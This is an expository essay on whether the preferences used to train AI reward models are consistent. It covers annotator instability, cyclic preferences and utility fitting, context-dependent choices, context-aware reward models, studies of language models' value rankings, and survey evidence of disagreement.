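When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. At the 20% rate, a developer who asks only once has a one-in-five chance of recording the answer that the person gives less often. If those departures are random, any two of the person's answers to that question will differ 32% of the time.

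Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of these changes. People changed their answers more when the features favoured different patients and the choice was close by their own standards, when they took more features into account, and when they took longer to decide. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

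Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict people's choices. One was a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's own answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and session models were both unstable than for the 147 people for whom both were stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers. But for the unstable people, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate the further ahead it predicted, which suggests that some of them were changing how they decided.

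Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers have to decide which of a person's preferences to train on. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, their earlier answers are the better guide, but if they were working out what mattered to them, the later ones are. Giving recent answers more weight suits the second case, while a method that tolerates noise is better for random slips. Developers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well. The participants were ordinary people judging imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions might be more consistent.

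### Would people correct themselves?

Perhaps people who break the conditions are making mistakes by their own standards. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people in a laboratory which rules, including transitivity and independence, they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. If someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were.

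Many people wanted to follow the rules, and many changed their choices to fit them. This supports treating at least some violations as errors and letting people correct their own. The inconsistent farmer, for example, could decide which of the three preferences to drop, instead of leaving that to a developer.

The experiment doesn't show that every violation is a mistake. Some people didn't revise, and pointing out a conflict may suggest that the experimenter expects them to fix it. Still, they could have dropped the rule instead, so the pressure to change a choice wasn't overwhelming. In ordinary training, annotators rarely get a chance to revise, because they judge one comparison after another and nobody shows them whether their answers conflict.

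### Fitting a utility to inconsistent answers

A developer who can't go back and ask can split the answers into a part that fits a utility function and a purely cyclic part. Suppose the inconsistent farmer would pay $6 to switch from sun to rain, $1 to switch from rain to snow, and $5 to switch from snow back to sun. The full cycle costs $12, an average of $4 per switch. That average is the cyclic part, and subtracting it from each payment leaves the consistent part.

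| Switch | Farmer would pay | Cyclic part | Consistent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to rain | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| Snow to sun | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| Rain to snow | $1 | $4 | −$3 |

The last column fits a utility of 3 for rain, 1 for sun and 0 for snow. The gaps between these utilities are the closest possible to the farmer's payments, measured by total squared error. The consistent payments add up to zero over a full circle, so the cyclic part accounts for the whole $12 and makes the farmer vulnerable to a money pump.

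The fitted utility reverses the farmer's preference for snow over rain and reduces the other two preferences to a third or less of their original size. The squares of the payments add up to 62, and the cyclic part accounts for 48 of that, or 77%. A developer who looked only at the scores 3, 1 and 0 would see nothing wrong. If the farmer had offered the same amount for each switch, the consistent part would be zero and all three outcomes would tie. Three answers marked only "chosen" and "rejected" also produce a tie, because they don't show which preference is weakest.

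Another option is to use the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. That keeps two of the farmer's three preferences, but without the payments, any of the three could be the one dropped. For long lists, no known method always finds such a ranking quickly.

The fitted ranking of two outcomes can also depend on which other outcomes are on the list. In *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, Klimenko (2015) proves this for rankings that score each option by its average advantage over the others. If the list contains only rain and snow, snow ranks first because the farmer would pay $1 to get it instead of rain. Adding sun puts rain first, because the farmer prefers rain to sun by $6 and sun to snow by $5, though the farmer's view of rain and snow hasn't changed. Klimenko doesn't regard this as irrational, because preferences between pairs don't settle how to choose from three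 options. But a developer could change which of two outcomes gets the higher reward by adding a third to the questionnaire.

A more cautious method keeps only the preferences that the person's other answers support. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, places A at least as high as B only if two things hold for every outcome C on the list. If the person ranks C at least as high as A, they must also rank C at least as high as B, and if they rank B at least as high as C, they must also rank A at least as high as C. Nishimura proves that this is the only method that meets six conditions he considers reasonable, including that it never infers a preference the person's choices didn't show and that it keeps every preference that isn't part of a cycle.

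For the inconsistent farmer, this method removes the preference for rain over sun, because the farmer ranks snow above rain but not above sun. It removes the other two preferences in the cycle for the same reason. The only preferences left are for rain, sun and snow over flood. These are enough for the weather machine to avoid floods, but not to choose among rain, sun and snow.

Nishimura assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking, and that mistakes have distorted it. But the farmer might have no such ranking. If the farmer saw that the three answers conflicted and still gave them, a best-fitting utility would be a compromise between them, and there would be no reason to think it represented what the farmer really wanted.

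### Language models' rankings of world events

Researchers have also tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from a 10% fall in global poverty to the model receiving a kayak. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three events formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25% of such groups.

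They then fitted a utility function in which each event's value varies randomly around an average. If event *x* has average μ(*x*) and spread σ(*x*), the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. This is similar to the Bradley–Terry model, except that some events can have noisier values than others. The larger the language model, the better its fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems, some of them disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

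These utilities stay fairly stable when the questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it with questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of a programming task. The resulting utilities were strongly correlated. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that paraphrasing questions about everyday decisions mostly made no difference to six models' choices, but reordering the options substantially changed all six models' choices.

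Mazeika and colleagues also saw effects of order, but interpreted them as indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. A model with no preference still has to answer, so always answering "A" could indicate a tie. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and helped the fitted utilities predict held-back choices more accurately.

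Averaging can also create a ranking that wasn't in the separate answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, including unfairness and disloyalty, with six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's more probable answers for each pair fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do this only about once in 400 sets, so the models weren't choosing at random.

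But reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may have been minor, since a single swap in a ranking of seven counts as a change. Others were not, and in one case Grok's ranking was almost reversed. A habit of picking the first option could cause this, as Mazeika and colleagues' explanation would suggest, but then the model hardly had a ranking of those violations at all. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have tidy and very similar rankings. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

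Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies in language models' choices even when they held the wording and order fixed. They had seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers propose that a model can have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions, like the visitor with three moods. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

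Chawla and colleagues' statistical test assumes the same amount of noise for every item. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* allow the noise to vary, so they could account for some of the irregularities, though not for a firm cycle like the one with the athlete. It is also doubtful that the separate rankings are competing values. Chawla and colleagues estimated that one small model had the equivalent of nearly five rankings of cities by population. Since that question has a right answer, guesswork seems a likelier explanation. Their method also became less reliable in tests on artificial data once there were five rankings to find.

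*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the deployment context also shifted models' rankings of countries. Such shifts can occur even when a model's rankings correlate across rewordings of the same question asked without a deployment context.

Even a stable ranking may not predict what a model does. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility in a little over 60% of questions that let them answer freely. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated that paper's procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices on average. But in behavioural experiments, it found a gap between the models' utilities and what they did.

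## Is a preference that changes with the context inconsistent?

Suppose a farmer prefers rain to sun when the soil is dry, which happens in 40% of weeks, and sun to rain otherwise. A developer asks the farmer "rain or sun?" every week for several years and records only the answers, about 40% of which are "rain". Two answers picked at random have a 48% chance of differing, compared with 50% for two coin flips, so the farmer seems to answer almost at random. But if the developer had also recorded the state of the soil, the answers would look consistent, because the farmer always gives the same answer when the soil is the same.

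A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the answers alone would score sun about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40) above rain. A weather machine trained on that score would choose sun every week and get every dry week wrong. More answers wouldn't help, because they would show the same 60–40 split.

This farmer breaks none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The answers seem to conflict only because the file uses one word, "rain", for two outcomes that the farmer values differently. Lambert lists dependence on context among the reasons why the conditions fail for the preferences used in training, but it doesn't make them fail in this case.

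### Three ways to record the context

The most direct repair is to describe the outcomes more finely. "Rain on dry soil" and "rain on moist soil" become separate outcomes, which the farmer can rank like any others, and the theorems about utility apply unchanged. But the valley's four kinds of weather become eight outcomes, and the number of pairs rises from six to 28. In 16 of those pairs the soil differs, such as rain on dry soil and sun on moist soil. The farmer never faces such a choice, since the machine sets the weather and not the soil, so the farmer would have to answer questions about imaginary choices.

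Economists often keep the descriptions of the outcomes unchanged and let their utility depend on the state of the world, meaning the facts the chooser can't control. The statistician Leonard Savage's standard 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty doesn't allow this, because it requires a preference between two consequences to hold in every state that could matter. The farmer breaks that rule if the consequences are just "rain" and "sun". State-dependent utility drops the rule and gives each combination of weather and soil its own utility.

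Suppose that rain is worth 10 more than sun to the farmer when the soil is dry, and 2 less when it is moist. A machine that can measure the soil should simply match the weather to it. A machine that can't should compare averages. Rain's average advantage is

$$0.4\times 10-0.6\times 2=2.8,$$

so the machine should choose rain every week, although the farmer would pick sun in most weeks. Counting the farmer's answers gives the opposite result, because each week gets one vote however much is at stake in it.

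If utility depends on the state, the developer can't use choices alone to separate what the farmer believes about the soil from how much the farmer cares about it. The farmer's choices depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the gap in utility. Someone who thinks the soil is dry in 20% of weeks, with a gap of 20 in those weeks and 1.5 in the others, would set a machine exactly as the farmer does, because 0.2 × 20 is also 4 and 0.8 × 1.5 is also 1.2. The developer needs another source for the probabilities, such as soil records.

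A more modest approach is to store only conditional preferences, such as "other things being equal, I prefer rain to sun if the soil is dry, and sun to rain if it is moist". Computer scientists represent these preferences with a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each feature of an outcome has a table that ranks its possible values, and arrows show which other features the ranking depends on. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible outcomes, but if the ranking for each feature depends on at most two others, ten tables of up to four lines each are enough to store the preferences.

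A CP-net contains only the order of outcomes, and often only part of it. The farmer's two statements don't imply whether rain on dry soil is better than sun on moist soil, or how much more is at stake when the soil is dry. They are enough for a machine with a soil sensor to choose between rain and sun, but a machine without a sensor couldn't calculate the 2.8 from them.

### When the other options are part of the context

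The economist Amartya Sen described cases in which a choice between two options depends on what else is available. In one from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without. Taking the last one would be rude, so the guest goes without. If the basket holds two apples, the guest happily takes one. Written as choices from menus, this looks irrational:

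- From {nothing, this apple}, the guest chooses nothing.
- From {nothing, this apple, another apple}, the guest chooses this apple.

This pattern violates the usual conditions for consistent choice, because adding a third option has reversed the choice between the first two. But anyone who knows the rules of good manners can see that the guest is following them. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

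Menus can affect choices for other reasons. In a much older example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. A restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a good cook, so the diner expects a better steak there. In 1997 Sen added cases in which it matters who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but refuse to hurry over and take it themselves.

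Menus may also affect training data when annotators rank several answers at once, as Ouyang and colleagues' annotators did. An annotator might prefer a confident answer to a cautious one when only those two are shown, but reverse that ranking after seeing a third answer that admits uncertainty and realising that the others should have too. If the rankings are stored as separate pairs, the data doesn't show which other answers the annotator saw.

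The conflict in the guest's choices disappears if we describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. But it isn't obvious how fine the descriptions should be. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík asks when an option still counts as the same option after the menu changes. He finds that choice theorists have no systematic answer and rely on intuition and modeling skill.

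### Could any choice break transitivity?

The philosopher John Broome illustrates this problem with a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home when the alternative was Rome isn't the same outcome as staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, since only the second is cowardly. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and he can rank them consistently from best to worst: an innocent stay at home, Rome, mountaineering, and a cowardly stay at home.

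If Maurice may redescribe his outcomes this way, so may everyone else. The inconsistent farmer, whose preferences for rain, sun and snow form a cycle, can claim that "rain when sun was the alternative" differs from "rain when snow was the alternative". Doing the same for sun and snow turns three outcomes into six, each of which appears in only one comparison. The cycle disappears, because a cycle needs at least one outcome to appear twice. A utility function that assigns 1 to the winner of each pair and 0 to the loser now fits his preferences. The same method works for any set of choices between pairs. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines the objection, which he credits to Broome, that redescribing outcomes can save transitivity from every counterexample only by leaving it with no content.

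An AI developer has a practical reason to worry about this defence, because the farmer's six numbers fit all three answers but are useless for anything else. If the machine can choose among rain, sun and snow all at once, none of the six outcomes is on offer, since each refers to a single alternative. Describing 1,000 outcomes this way would produce 999,000, each appearing in exactly one pair, so a reward defined on them would amount to a copy of the answers.

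Broome limits which differences count. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A farmer can rationally care whether rain falls on dry soil, because the crop depends on it. But if the rain and its effects are the same whether the rejected alternative was snow or sun, the inconsistent farmer has no reason to care which it was. The farmer's six outcomes are then reduced to the original three, and the preferences are cyclic again. Whether Maurice's preferences are cyclic depends on whether he has reason to mind being a coward.

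Somebody has to judge what is worth caring about before anyone can test whether a preference is consistent. Suppose a hotel owner prefers sun to rain, except when a rival's outdoor pool is full of guests. Someone who thinks people can have reason to spite a rival would call this a consistent preference that depends on the context, while someone who thinks spite is never a reason would call it a contradiction. They agree about every choice the owner makes, so more data about those choices could not settle their disagreement.

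The money pump argument also depends on this judgement. After a full cycle, the inconsistent farmer has paid a dollar and is back with rain. If "rain after an offer of sun" really is a different outcome from rain alone, the farmer has bought that difference, and the dollar was wasted only if the difference has no value.

Broome uses this argument against the view, named after David Hume, that reason can require preferences to be consistent but can't dictate what people should care about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of that view. According to the article, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision already includes everything relevant to the person deciding, so the theory can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. On this account, the differences that count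 are the ones the person cares about, whether or not it is reasonable to care about them.

That is a fair defense of decision theory, but the developer still has to find out what each person cares about, and choices alone may not reveal it. No menu could offer both "rain when sun is the only alternative" and "rain when snow is the only alternative", so the farmer can't show that the difference matters by choosing between them. The developer would have to ask the farmer and then decide whether to believe the answer.

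### Contexts that change the value and contexts that only sway the chooser

Dry soil makes rain more valuable, but other circumstances affect what people choose without changing what they will get from it. A car lasts for years, so the weather on the day of purchase should make little difference to which car is best. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, using data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions. They found that whether people buy a convertible or a four-wheel-drive car depends strongly on the weather at the time. They considered several rational explanations, but none could fully account for the effect.

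Purchases alone can't show that buyers made a mistake by their own standards, but returns can help. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate that customers are 3.95% more likely to return a cold-weather item ordered from a catalogue if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. This relative increase is small. If 100 of every 1,000 orders were normally returned, about 104 would be returned at the lower temperature. But it is what one would expect if some people order a coat because they feel cold that day and later wish they hadn't. Conlin and colleagues attribute it to projection bias, in which people know that their tastes will change but underestimate by how much.

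*Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that more air conditioners sell on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy days, while sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on the weather stay the same. So the weather doesn't seem to affect sales by putting people in the mood to shop. But the same heat can give people a good reason to buy and also lead them to choose badly, which complicates the distinction between value and sway. Someone who buys an air conditioner in a heatwave can use it that night. On hot days, though, buyers also search less and choose less efficient models, and they will pay for the extra electricity for years.

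To separate the two kinds of context, it helps to ask whether the circumstance will still matter when the outcome arrives. Suppose a developer asks the farmer during a dry week to choose the weather for a week next spring. The value of rain that week will depend on the state of the soil then, and today's soil matters only as a clue to it. If today's soil changes the farmer's answer by more than that clue justifies, it is swaying the farmer without changing what the rain will be worth. Checking which circumstances improve predictions doesn't separate the two kinds, because the day's weather predicts car sales just as the soil predicts the farmer's answers.

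The developer should record both the state of the soil and the conditions under which the farmer answered, but use them differently. When the machine sets the weather in spring, it should measure the soil then and give the reward model the result. It shouldn't give the reward model the conditions under which the farmer answered. The developer should average over those instead, for example by asking on both dry and wet days, and should treat the wording of a question the same way.

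To sort contexts this way, we have to judge what people have reason to care about, as Broome's solution also requires. We could make this judgement less arbitrary by using customers' own later verdicts, such as their decisions to return orders, instead of an outsider's opinion. But those verdicts are also made in a context. A customer may return a coat only because it arrived on a mild day, which is no better a reason than the weather on the day they ordered it.

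### Context as an input to the reward model

Once a developer has chosen which circumstances to use, adding them to a reward model is easy in principle. The usual Bradley–Terry formula already has a place for them:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

Here *y* and *y*′ are two answers, σ is the model's S-shaped function, and *x* is the recorded context. In most training data, *x* is only the user's prompt. A developer can add the soil, the user's job or a description of the task to *x*, and the ranking of the same two answers can then reverse as *x* changes.

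Adding context removes some conflicts but not all of them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the formula can match a set of preferences exactly only if, within each context, the odds of one outcome beating another are the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each outcome. It follows that the odds around any circle of three must multiply to 1:

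$$\frac{P(\text{rain}\succ\text{sun})}{P(\text{sun}\succ\text{rain})}\times\frac{P(\text{sun}\succ\text{snow})}{P(\text{snow}\succ\text{sun})}\times\frac{P(\text{snow}\succ\text{rain})}{P(\text{rain}\succ\text{snow})}=1.$$

The visitor with three moods makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 in each pair. The three odds multiply to 8, so no scores fit. If the developer records the mood, the answers split into three ordinary rankings, and scores can order the outcomes correctly in each one. The inconsistent farmer gives the same circular answers in every context, so no extra input would help.

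Often nobody has recorded the context, so the system has to guess it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose that the system first work out the context and then, as a separate step, judge which answer is better in it. They argue that many, perhaps most, of annotators' comparisons have no single right result. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

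Their analysis shows how mistakes in the two steps add up. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two answers, averaged over the possible contexts, and let Δ_z be the difference in one particular context *z*, which has probability *p*(*z*) given the prompt. A hat marks the model's estimate of each quantity. Then

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\;\le\;\sum_z p(z)\,\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big|\;+\;\sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z)-\hat p(z)\big|.$$

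The left-hand sum measures the model's error in estimating preferences within each context, and the right-hand sum measures its error in estimating which context applies. The proof uses an imaginary model with the real model's preference estimates but the correct context probabilities. The distance from the truth to the imaginary model gives the left-hand sum, and the distance from the imaginary model to the real one gives the right-hand sum.

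For the dry-soil farmer, for example, the true advantage of rain over sun is 10 on dry soil and −2 on moist soil. The soil is dry in 40% of weeks, so the average advantage is 2.8. Suppose the model estimates the advantages as 8 and −3, and the share of dry weeks as 30%. Its average is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3, which is 2.5 too low. Errors in the estimated preferences account for 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 of this, and the error in the soil estimate accounts for 8 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1. Correcting only the soil estimate would reduce the error to 1.4.

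Mistakes about the context matter only when the context affects the preference. If the model mistakes dry soil for moist soil, its estimate of rain's advantage over sun changes by 11. But the farmer ranks every other kind of weather above a flood whatever the soil is like, so the same mistake would probably have little effect on the machine's choice between sun and flood.

Deciding how much detail to include in the context raises the same problem as redescribing outcomes. With no context, all of the error comes from misjudging preferences. If the context is "the preferred answer is this one", judging the preference is trivial, but working out the context is as hard as writing the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that there is a smooth trade-off between these extremes, and that a good context settles many comparisons at once.

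### Do language models use the context?

This approach depends on models using the context they are given. To test that, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the context alone determines which of two answers is better. Each pair of answers comes with two contexts that reverse the preference. In one example, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer focuses on nutrition and history, and the other on the economics of the food industry. The first is better for a student on a nutrition course, and the second for a student in a business competition. A model that ignores the context can't score above 50%.

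The researchers gave the context as a short criterion, such as "incorporates verified nutritional facts", or as a scenario from which the model had to infer what the user needed. Human checkers reviewed 100 samples of each kind and agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The researchers also further trained a small reward model, based on the language model Mistral 7B, on about 34,000 examples, some from the new data.

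| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral reward model, before extra training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral reward model, after extra training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

The models in the table used the context, since without it they all scored close to 50%. The further-trained model's results on criteria and scenarios overstate its ability, because its training examples came from the same process as the test. Its result on Multifaceted Bench, which another group built, is better evidence that the training taught a general skill.

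Some models barely changed their judgments even when researchers told them that bad answers should win. The researchers measured how often the models agreed with the ordinary preferences in a dataset called Preference Bench, so following the instruction should have lowered agreement. Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters agreed 88.3% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% with it. The further-trained Mistral model's agreement fell from 91.3% to 29.3%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, its agreement fell only from 77.2% to 51.8%.

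The Chatbot Arena conversations also show how hard it is to guess a context. Pitis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest a plausible context for each of 1,000 comparisons by real users, based on the prompt and the two answers. This raised the further-trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to only 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had preferred, its suggested contexts raised the accuracy to 90.9%. A context written with knowledge of the user's choice can reveal that choice, so the 90.9% figure isn't a fair measure of prediction. But the small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the choice suggests that finding the right context was a large part of the difficulty.

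It may be easier to learn about a person than to guess the context of each question. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the test answers as each user would. Without a profile, the further-trained Mistral model matched those choices 52.8% of the time on average. With the true profile, it matched them 80.3% of the time. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from the user's earlier choices, it averaged 63.7% after two choices and 76.2% after 32. For one user, the model began at 31.3%, which is worse than guessing, so its default assumptions conflicted with what that user wanted. It rose to 76.4% after 32 choices.

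Real people's preferences might be harder to learn. GPT-4 Turbo both made the imaginary users' choices and inferred their profiles, and a real person's habits may not fit a short description as neatly. The researchers point out that their new data are synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single exchanges, and that the field needs comparisons by real people who also record the context.

Treating the user as part of the context works for a chatbot because it can give different answers to different people. A developer could also label each comparison in the valley's data "farmer", "holidaymaker" or "skier", and the three groups' rankings would no longer conflict in the data. But everyone in the valley gets the same weather, so the machine would still have to choose between the three rankings.

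## How much do people disagree, and is it more than noise?

In the valley, farmers and skiers prefer rain to sun and holidaymakers prefer sun to rain, so 65% of people answer "rain" and 35% answer "sun". The same split would appear if nobody had a firm view and everyone picked rain 65% of the time. A reward that puts rain slightly above sun is a fairly good description of people who waver like this, but it doesn't describe anyone in a population where 65% always want rain and the rest always want sun.

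A developer can tell whether people waver or firmly disagree by asking each person the same question twice. If everyone has a 65% chance of saying "rain" and a 35% chance of saying "sun" each time, and the two answers are independent, a person's answers match with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%. If everyone is firm, the two answers always match.

| Population | Share answering "rain" | Two answers match |
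|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks rain 65% of the time | 65% | 54.5% |
| Half waver like that, half are firm | 65% | 77.3% |
| Everyone is firm | 65% | 100% |

More generally, suppose each person has their own probability of picking rain. If those probabilities have average *m* and variance *v* across the population, then

$$P(\text{match})=m^2+(1-m)^2+2v.$$

The first two terms also equal the chance that two different people, picked at random, give the same answer. So disagreement between people is more than noise if people agree with themselves more often than with one another. The variance is half the difference between those two rates.

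With one anonymous answer per person, the developer can calculate only *m*. Each answer has a 65% chance of being "rain" in all three populations, so even a million more answers wouldn't distinguish them. Collecting two answers from each person doesn't help either unless someone records which answers came from the same person. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to tell whether their disagreement was more than noise, we also need to know how often each annotator would have repeated their own answer.

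The test can also make people look more consistent than they are. They may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, and someone who always clicks on the left-hand option will give the same answer each time unless the developer swaps the sides. A change in circumstances can make a stable preference look inconsistent. The farmer whose preference depends on the soil gives different answers in 48% of randomly chosen pairs of weeks, although it always depends on the soil in the same way.

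### Disasters and winters

Most surveys ask each question once, but they can still show that disagreement isn't all noise if the answers vary systematically with who is answering. In a 2009 study, W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between policies that would prevent different kinds of deaths. According to Vanderbilt Law School, people on average valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster, and about as highly as preventing one in traffic.

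That ratio is an average across people who differed. Those who had lived through a hurricane gave each disaster death about 37% more weight than other people did. The gap between terrorism and disasters remained after Viscusi accounted for differences in how likely people thought each risk was. The university's summary mentions two reasons for the gap, dread of terrorism and a feeling that people who live where disasters strike are partly responsible for the risk they face.

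Researchers can also infer preferences from where people choose to live. The political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin built an index of Americans' weather preferences from earlier research on how weather affects local population growth. In 2016 they reported that 80% of Americans lived in counties where the weather had become more pleasant over four decades, mainly because winters were milder.

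In The Conversation's *Has climate change really improved U.S. weather?* (2016), a scientist from the National Center for Atmospheric Research objects that the index leaves out heat waves, droughts and floods, which do most of the damage, because it uses average temperatures in January and July, total rainfall and the number of wet days. He also points out that skiers don't want warmer winters. Adding floods would improve the index for everybody, but no single index can be right for both skiers and people who hate the cold.

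Sinha, Caulkins and Cropper (2017), in *Household location decisions and the value of climate amenities*, estimated how much people's tastes in climate differ. They compared the city where each of 54,008 American households lived in 2000 with the other cities it could have chosen, taking account of pay, housing costs, local attractions and the burden of leaving the household head's birthplace. Any money people give up to live somewhere with mild winters measures how much they value those winters.

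| Households | Average value of a winter 1°F warmer | Share preferring colder winters |
|---|---|---|
| All | $709 | 35% |
| Head aged 25 to 55 | $518 | 36% |
| Head over 55 | $1,035 | 31% |
| Moved to another city between 1995 and 2000 | $983 | 29% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the estimated average and spread, assuming that tastes form a bell curve. A bell curve always puts some people on each side of zero, so the exact shares are uncertain. The differences between regions are easier to trust. The average value ranged from $1,324 in the South Atlantic states to −$93 in the states from North Dakota to Missouri, where the average household would pay a small amount to keep its winters cold.

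Ignoring these differences hides who disagrees and distorts estimates of a policy's value. Under one projection of climate change, winters in the Northeast warm more than summers. Households there would pay $1,243 for that change if they had the national average tastes, but only $368 given the tastes estimated for people who live there.

The table also suggests a problem with inferring everyone's preferences from population growth. Recent movers value warm winters 39% more than households in general, and they have more influence on which places grow.

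However, the amount of disagreement the researchers find depends on their model. When Sinha and colleagues left out the cost of moving away from one's birthplace, the estimated differences in taste for winter temperatures almost vanished. The estimated average taste also depends on the method. *Do Discrete Choice Approaches to Valuing Urban Amenities Yield Different Results* (Sinha, Caulkins and Cropper, 2018) used the same census data to compare this method with an older one that infers the value of a climate from wages and house prices. The newer method's average value for warmer winters was about four times as large.

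### Moral choices

The largest survey of moral disagreement is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each scenario had two possible outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or two young passengers. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It measured how much each feature, such as age, changed a character's chance of being spared. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

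The researchers then compared the average preferences of 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan and Indonesia, and the Southern one includes much of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The preference for sparing humans over pets was also weaker in the Southern cluster.

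Random wavering alone would not produce such a pattern, because there is no reason for it to differ between Japan and Brazil. Who visited the site might explain part of it. Visitors found the site themselves, and most were young men who had been to college, so the averages don't represent whole countries. Countries in the same cluster have similar averages, but the people within each country can still be deeply divided.

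### Answers from AI systems

Disagreement is also common when people compare chatbots' answers. *FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, gives figures for two datasets in which several people judged the same answers. Annotators disagreed on 39% of about 10,000 comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

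*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements in these two datasets into ten types under four headings: unclear requests, the style of the answer, refusals to answer, and mistakes by annotators. Most disagreements came from unclear requests or from style, such as how long or detailed an answer should be, rather than from mistakes. Some of them reflect missing context. If a user asks for a poem without saying how long it should be, annotators have to guess, and a fuller request would remove some of their disagreement. But two people can understand a request the same way and still prefer different styles.

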